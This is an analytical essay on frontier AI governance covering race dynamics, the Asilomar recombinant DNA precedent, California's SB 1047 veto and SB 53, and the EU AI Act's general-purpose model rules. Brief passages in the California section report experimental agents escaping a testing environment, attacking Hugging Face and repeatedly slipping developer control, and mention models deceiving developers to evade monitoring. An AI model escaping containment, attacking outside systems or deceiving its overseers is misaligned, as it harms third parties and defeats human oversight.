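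Dafoe's *AI Governance* describes how competitors who see large gains from being ahead may "cut corners" on safety. Its commercial examples are Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars, both of which involved fatal accidents. Aviation also shows that competition and safety can coexist, since one regulator sets the same minimum safety standard for every airline in a country.

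A state's laws mostly stop at its border. If American developers must test for a month and Chinese ones needn't, the commercial race becomes a race between countries. Dafoe considers rivalry between great powers among the hardest problems to govern, because no authority stands above them to enforce a bargain. He illustrates the danger with a simple model in which two rational rivals keep raising the level of risk until one gives up. In this model, each side loses, on average, a third of what it thinks the prize is worth. If leaders thought winning the AI race would improve on the present situation as much as nuclear war would worsen it, they would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

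Real leaders may be more cautious than the players in this model, and may think the prize is smaller. But the model suggests that states may be more reckless than firms, which undermines the simple argument that reckless firms need a prudent state to restrain them. The coordination argument is therefore strong for developers within one jurisdiction and much weaker across borders. Companies still need governments to coordinate across borders, since they can't sign a treaty or inspect a foreign military laboratory themselves. Dafoe thinks the worst risks may ultimately require strong global institutions, which would be unprecedented and could themselves concentrate too much power.

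### Secrets on both sides

A government may know things about an attacker that a developer can't find out. An intelligence service might learn that a particular group has recruited microbiologists, or that foreign agents have tried to steal a company's model weights. One such report could change a decision. In the earlier example of a month-long test, secret evidence that raised the estimated chance of a flaw from 0.5% to 2% would make the test worth its cost.

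Developers also have information that outsiders lack, such as failed safety tests, accidents inside the company and abilities removed before release. They may publish it, but they have an obvious reason to publish the reassuring parts first. A legislature can require every developer to report serious incidents, and a court can order a company to hand over documents, while researchers and journalists can only ask. Voluntary testing, such as the work of the United Kingdom's AISI, gives officials some of this information for as long as developers cooperate.

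Requiring companies to report every dangerous ability they find can discourage them from looking hard, and a company that looks carefully may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. A government can reduce this problem by requiring the tests as well as the results, but then it has to know which tests to require.

Secrecy causes more trouble for the evidence test. Officials who restrict a model because of a classified report can't show the report to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is well founded, a panic, or a favour to a competitor. An intelligence service may also prefer to keep a software flaw secret so it can exploit it, even though a warning would protect everyone else. Courts and legislative committees with security clearance can check some of this. The information argument is strongest for governments that use such checks, and it is a poor reason to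 trust a government that simply says it knows more.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even a perfectly informed company might have no right to make some decisions. A mountaineer can accept a 1% chance of death because the life at risk is her own. A developer that accepts a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe does so on behalf of people who have never used its product and wouldn't share its profits. It can't ask each of them for consent, so the usual substitute is a public decision by someone the public can remove.

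Dafoe's list of what a governing institution needs includes a legitimate claim to represent the people affected, as well as technical and institutional competence. By this standard, an AI company could be better than a government at measuring a risk and still be the wrong body to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

However, an election gives only a vague mandate. Voters choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and dozens of other subjects, and the winner may never have mentioned frontier models. An American president has a better claim to decide for Americans than a company does, but it isn't clear that he has a much better claim to decide for Nigerians, who can't vote for him.

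The mandate argument can also justify a bad decision, since a majority may knowingly accept too much risk or forbid something useful. It establishes only who should answer for the decision. That matters most for choices about values, such as how to balance innovation and safety, and less for measurements, such as whether a model can find flaws in banking software.

### Will governments act in time?

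Governments might be useful partners but still act too late. Many stories about AI disaster assume that society will hardly react until it has no options left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm", meaning no event after which everybody would know that the danger was real and that acting on it was socially acceptable.

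In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that society was already responding to the risk, even though AI was still doing relatively little harm. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, the United Kingdom had held an international summit on AI safety, and many leading scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction. Barnett expected AI to improve noticeably over years rather than suddenly, so that people would see particular failures, study them and tighten the rules as their fears grew. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

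Barnett did not predict that the rules would be good. He worried more about hasty ones, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That law made it illegal to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, even when no copying took place, and some critics say it discouraged security research. He concluded that campaigners should work on the quality of regulation, because some regulation was coming anyway. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he has since questioned one reason for imposing heavy regulation immediately, based on how strong he expects the social response to be.

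One critic asked how often such political talk had led to serious action, and worried that governments would delay or dilute their plans and then move on to the next crisis. Others thought advanced AI might be too hard to control with any normal amount of regulation, and were troubled that the British summit had not considered a moratorium. Visible harm is also an unreliable way to detect deception in particular, because successful deception leaves less visible evidence.

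Barnett has been right about the attention. It is less clear whether attention leads to lasting rules, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His argument also relies on the kind of public reaction that produced the Alar panic, and that reaction can push governments towards the wrong danger. His prediction is most plausible for dangers that grow slowly and give repeated warnings, and least plausible for a large, rare disaster with no smaller versions.

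### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Biologists faced a similar choice when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread a toxin, antibiotic resistance or a cancer-causing virus. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

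In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met a small group of scientists at MIT to discuss the danger of combining DNA from different organisms. Their open letter appeared in *Science* that July. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how the letter asked researchers to stop two types of experiment. One put antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked it, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, the letter asked only for caution. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

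About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had little data. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, but he now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments and interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* reports that the participants judged the technology too important to restrict and chose strict guidelines instead.

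The guidelines matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Physical containment meant safety cabinets, sealed rooms and similar equipment. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) presented the conclusions that June.

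The scientists were acting under some pressure. Michigan Public (2025) reports that lawyers at Asilomar warned them that less well-informed people would step in if they didn't take the lead. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an account of the meeting and its fiftieth anniversary, the historian Cobb (2025) concludes that participants accepted reform because they feared harsher federal rules. If so, the government's power to make rules improved the outcome before it had made any.

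In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines that banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and set containment levels for the rest. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH funding. Private companies, which didn't depend on that funding, had no legal duty to follow them.

That summer Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held public hearings, asked for a halt to the riskier work and appointed a review board of local people who were not specialists. The board heard testimony from both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council made this law. The ordinance covered universities and also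 companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind. The episode suggests that ordinary citizens, given time and access to experts, can reach a moderate decision about a frightening technology.

Congress considered going further. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate the research. None became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because new evidence suggested the research was less risky than feared. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In 1979 researchers reported that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of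 1978, and by 1982 most experiments needed few special precautions.

This decision was unusually good in its timing and in how it was corrected. The precautions came before the technology had spread widely, and officials loosened them when experiments showed less danger than people had feared. Some research took longer than necessary, and the precautions may have prevented no accidents, but that doesn't make them a mistake given what anyone knew in 1975.

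AI developers are harder to influence in this way. The NIH paid for much of the research it was regulating, whereas frontier developers mostly raise their own money. Biologists could also answer a narrow question, such as whether a strain survives in the gut, and rely on the answer for years. Test results for one frontier model are a weaker guide to the next, and a government that loosened its rules after a good result might have to tighten them again within months.

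### The questions that Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the Asilomar meeting to laboratory safety and left out deliberate misuse. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that many participants were worried about biological weapons, but the organisers ruled the subject out because they feared an alarmist overreaction. They said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with it. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, but Cobb writes that it had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved.

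Money was also missing from the discussion. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to discover a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a central technique. If others had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. Berg's reaction suggests that he wasn't acting for profit, but the episode illustrates why a regulator's financial interests should be public.

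The historian Susan Wright considers the conference's narrow agenda a political choice. In comments quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, she argues that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, so its organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the model of scientific self-regulation that the meeting established as a more important legacy than its particular rules. If Wright is correct, later scientists who copy that model may also decide in advance which dangers to consider.

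The organisers' decision to discuss only safety can be defended on practical grounds. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a non-scientist who took part in the 1975 meeting recalled a later gathering of participants and outside experts, whose consensus was that the original meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety. Three and a half days was enough for 150 people to agree on how to contain bacteria, but probably not on patents and germ warfare as well.

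But a narrow agenda is defensible only if someone else takes up what it leaves out. Biologists couldn't investigate a secret Soviet programme, so it was reasonable to leave the issue of weapons to governments. The convention they relied on, though, didn't come into force until March 1975, a month after the meeting, and it didn't provide for routine inspections that could catch a country cheating.

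## California's veto and the law that followed

The biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules partly because they feared that a legislature would write harsher ones. By 2024 the leading AI developers had made safety commitments too. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, called his bill, SB 1047, a "commonsense measure" to write those commitments into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator.

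### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have had the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. Very few start-ups would have come near either threshold.

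The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

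The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, then publish the plan with trade secrets removed. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year.

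Only the state's Attorney General could sue under these provisions. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

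The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care", so it worked much like the negligence rule that Shavell analysed. It also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers. That comparison is not much help, though, if the similar developers are all careless.

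### Who fought over it

Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March version, which set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. By August, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency had replaced that body, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024). Members could have no financial interest in a company the board regulated, though the bill gave one seat to the AI industry.

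The August amendments also relaxed the standard for developers from reasonable assurance of safety to reasonable care, and removed the threat of perjury charges. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for a narrower bill. After the amendments, its chief executive told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Most of the industry still opposed it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier, argued that the federal government should make such rules. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as a global hub (CalChamber, 2024).

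The claim that start-ups would bear the cost fits poorly with the $100 million threshold. A more careful argument is that many start-ups build on models whose weights Meta and others publish, and Meta might stop publishing weights if it feared being sued over what strangers did with its models.

The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which together issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, also supported it. Legislators passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia article on the bill.

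Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both cited polls to show that the public agreed with them. After the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) accused Newsom of defying voters. In late August the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had found 70% of Californians in support. Its question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm but left out the costs. The Chamber of Commerce's own poll found 28% in support and 46% opposed, after telling respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring state bureaucrats. The Chamber's wording was less accurate, since the bill exempted nearly all small start-ups. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so both polls mainly measured how people react to one side's description of it.

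### The veto as a risk argument

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He objected to the bill's size threshold, its failure to account for how people use a model, and its lack of evidence.

He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right about the technology, and the bill had a related flaw that he didn't mention. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but not the $100 million cost floor, which would have risen only with inflation. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations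 then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rental price halves, the same training costs $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model even though it is no safer.

A gap in a rule is normally a reason to widen the rule, but the veto left large models uncovered as well as small ones. Newsom's two complaints also conflict, because a bill without a threshold would have burdened the small companies whose innovation he wanted to protect.

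His objection about use was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. The objection makes sense for errors and discrimination, where the risk depends heavily on whether a model is sorting job applications or suggesting recipes. It is much weaker for weapons, because a terrorist could ask the same model that suggests recipes about pathogens.

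The demand for evidence is the most defensible part of the veto message. Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities were heading, and in 2024 no frontier model had come close to causing a critical harm. He could reasonably think that a year of study was worth the delay. But he did not estimate the harm the delay might cause, and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. Acting on known risks while only studying the others will tend to make governments respond late to rare disasters.

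Newsom also had political reasons to hesitate. Silicon Valley's opposition to the bill made the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Twelve days before the veto, he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on AI, especially on developers who publish their models. In his veto message, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Having those companies in his state made his stated reasons easier for him to accept, though none of this shows that he disbelieved them.

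### What the experts recommended

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to study the problem: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li's independence was open to question because she had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August and her start-up, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz. But the 24 outside reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio, who had supported the bill.

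*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025 after a public draft in March. It took no position on any particular bill. The researchers relied on an international scientific review by 96 experts, developers' published safety tests, and three historical comparisons: the early internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and the energy industry. They ran no new experiments. Tobacco and oil companies had withheld or misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms, and the researchers took this as a reason to have outsiders check safety claims, though they noted that AI companies' motives may differ.

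The report also undercuts part of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes prediction and simulation as well as observed harm, because nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want officials to revise them as the technology changes. Between the draft and the final version, they found more evidence that models could help novices with biological weapons or deceive their developers. They also found support for Newsom's concern about size in the DeepSeek R1 model, which needed less computing to reach a given level of performance.

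Their main recommendations were public disclosure, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents, and third-party evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators. SB 53 adopted the first three and requires officials to review its definitions every year. It only requires large developers to explain how they use third-party evaluators, and it gives those evaluators no legal protection. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals had also included mandatory audits and a "kill switch".

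### The two texts compared

SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ figure that Newsom had criticised, but it drops the cost floor and puts the heavier duties on companies with large revenues (GovBuddy, *SB 53*).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
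| **Duties** | Reasonable care, a safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| **Incident reporting** | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
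| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of training compute cost for a first harmful violation, then 30%; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **Whistleblowers** | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks |

The most important difference is who sets the standard. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer's precautions were inadequate. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to describe its own precautions truthfully in a public framework and follow them, so a company with a weak framework can still comply with the law. Rivals, journalists and customers can read the framework, which puts some pressure on companies to write a respectable one. The $1 million penalty adds little pressure, because it is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

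SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on one subject, the models that developers use internally. A large developer must regularly report catastrophic risks from these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. SB 1047's yearly compliance statement would have covered only models in commercial or public use.

Newsom could defend signing a law with the kind of threshold he had rejected. If a threshold covers the wrong company, requiring it to publish a document does less harm than exposing it to a large penalty. This is a reasonable argument for the lighter law, but it isn't in the veto message.

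### The law meets its first incidents

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Outsiders can't yet judge how well its reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

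SB 53 does not clearly cover this attack. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is injured or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that description. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, because it would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request, or a failure of technical controls, whenever either demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A law focused mainly on how customers use a model, as Newsom wanted in 2024, might have missed the attack completely because the agents were still being tested.

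The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state wants a court to order safer testing and, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), to make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The state still has to prove its allegations. If the figure is right, though, the Attorney General's investigators learned of losses of control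 that a year of compulsory disclosure had not made public.

California sued OpenAI, a company that helps fund the state's budget. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is some evidence that the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can act against the state's financial interest.

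### Auditors, and a governor's change of mind

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register from 2029, and bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or companies they have a stake in. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, approved by the state and called an independent verification organisation.

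Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. If a developer is sued over harm from its model, a court may treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive. Critics object that the industry backed the laws. Companies have reason to like them, since audits are optional and a good one may help in court. The final text of SB 813 gives developers much less protection from lawsuits than early versions did, but it still has the company choose and pay its auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests models, who told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

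Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed them up and asked a new group of experts what else the state should do. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the group's proposals in November. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters reports that the group also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours and whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees. Under one proposal, officials could assign auditors to companies, which would directly address the soft pressure. California has none of these powers yet, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI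 models* notes, and legislators would have to approve them.

Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. Two years later, he proposed letting the state order them to do so. New evidence could explain the change, since AI agents had by then escaped from several companies' tests, but so could politics. CBS News reports in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* that he leaves office in January and has not ruled out running for president in 2028, and he presents the proposals as a contrast with President Trump. His successor will have to deal with the downsides. In *California's AI Contradiction*, the free-market R Street Institute had already accused him of dropping his own standard of evidence in an earlier AI order, issued 18 months after the veto.

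### Did lobbying weaken the bill, or did delay improve it?

People who think lobbying spoiled a sound bill can point to the November proposals. SB 1047 included outside audits, fast incident reports, protection for contractors and a means of shutting models down, and the companies that opposed it were spared all four. The expert report wasn't the reason the audits were lost, because Bommasani and colleagues favoured third-party evaluation. They also can't take much credit for the safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection in SB 53, since SB 1047 already had versions of all three.

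The case for delay is that the year produced rules on internal use, a public report for each new model, and a law the governor would sign. Support in the legislature hardly changed, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. The governor's decision did change, and a stronger bill might have met a second veto. Demsetz advised comparing arrangements that could really exist, and in 2025 the alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. A lighter law was also easier to defend while politicians in Washington were trying to override state AI rules.

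Lobbying seems to explain the missing audits and small penalties better than expert advice does, though expert advice seems the better explanation for some of the new disclosure duties. But the legislature could have added those duties to SB 1047 and kept the rest of the bill. Drafts and meeting records from the governor's office in September 2024 would help show whether he decided on the veto before he had reasons for it. Comparing each change in SB 53 with the companies' letters and the experts' advice would also help.

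The lawsuit may help show whether the lighter law made anyone less safe. If OpenAI's internal documents show that the testing environment violated the company's own safety plan, an annual auditor under SB 1047 would have had a fair chance of noticing before July 2026. But an auditor checking compliance with the plan could easily have missed the problem if the plan never considered that agents might escape.

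## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

California's legislators set out to regulate frontier models. The European Union added its rules for them midway through negotiating a law about something else.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most others nearly alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which don't fit a scheme based on use. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, both had to agree to the proposal before it could become law.

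### France changes its mind

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that France proposed bringing general-purpose models into the Act around mid-2022. That was roughly six months before the release of ChatGPT, which usually gets the credit for their inclusion. ChatGPT turned a technical amendment into a political priority. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", the usual term at the time.

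By then France had an AI company to protect, the Paris start-up Mistral, which raised €105 million that same month. Cédric O, whom Kraus describes as a co-founder, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party. He warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

On 9 November 2023 a technical committee of the Council met to discuss the rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against regulating foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Ten days later Euractiv (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", although a code would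 have bound only the companies that signed it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises the paper's argument as being that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. Newsom made much the same claim when he vetoed SB 1047, and it is just as weak here when applied to weapons. It also shifts the work to the wrong company. If the law covers only applications, a ten-person firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must answer for flaws it can neither see nor repair.

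France's reversal does badly on the test of independence. Nothing learned between mid-2022 and late 2023 suggested that general-purpose models were safer than people had thought, and the new models were much more capable. The main change was that France now had an AI company to protect. Verfassungsblog (2023) and Taylor Wessing attribute the three governments' position to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, though Kraus suspects that much richer technology companies also influenced the wider shift. A government can reasonably want a domestic AI industry so that its country doesn't depend entirely on American suppliers. That argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

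### The compromise and its threshold

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after AI experts sent the German government a letter of protest. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with somewhat lighter requirements for developers who release their models openly. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

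The London research institute Chatham House writes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken these rules. The rules are weaker than the Parliament's version, which put risk duties on all foundation models, but France and Germany didn't get the self-regulation they wanted. By outside estimates at the end of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the line between the tiers, and the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released were below it.

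The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

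At the chip prices assumed earlier for SB 1047, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. That was a lot for a start-up in 2023, but it is not much for an ambitious one now. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold. Some were by then far behind the frontier, and a fixed threshold will catch more such models every year as the industry grows.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model exactly at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the operations, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, and escape the presumption. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, but the threshold doesn't count that computing because it happens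 after training.

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds won't work because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them the same year, but only as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine. The Act mostly uses its threshold this way. Officials can add a model, exempt one or change the threshold without a new law. This makes the Act's threshold better designed than SB 1047's, which had a fixed cost floor, but it relies on the Commission having staff who can tell which small models are dangerous.

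### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act's duties, such as assessing systemic risks, are too broad to show engineers what to do in practice, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with the details. They published it in July 2025, about two months late, after collecting comments from companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

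The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They agree to write down in advance which levels of risk they will not accept. They also agree to test their models for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

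Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted a code instead of legal duties, but this code supplements them.

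Chatham House calls the code highly contested and, because it isn't binding, vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. That seems only partly right, because although American officials could persuade companies to withdraw from the code, those companies would keep their legal duties and lose a convenient way to prove they meet them. The bigger weakness is that regulators depend heavily on what providers write about themselves.

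### Why the Commission delayed its own law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and included a ban added during the negotiations.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties for general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Unchanged |
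| **Commission's power to enforce those duties** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring** | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI inside regulated products** | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent** | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's first reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished writing the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, a priority since Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology in a 2024 report.

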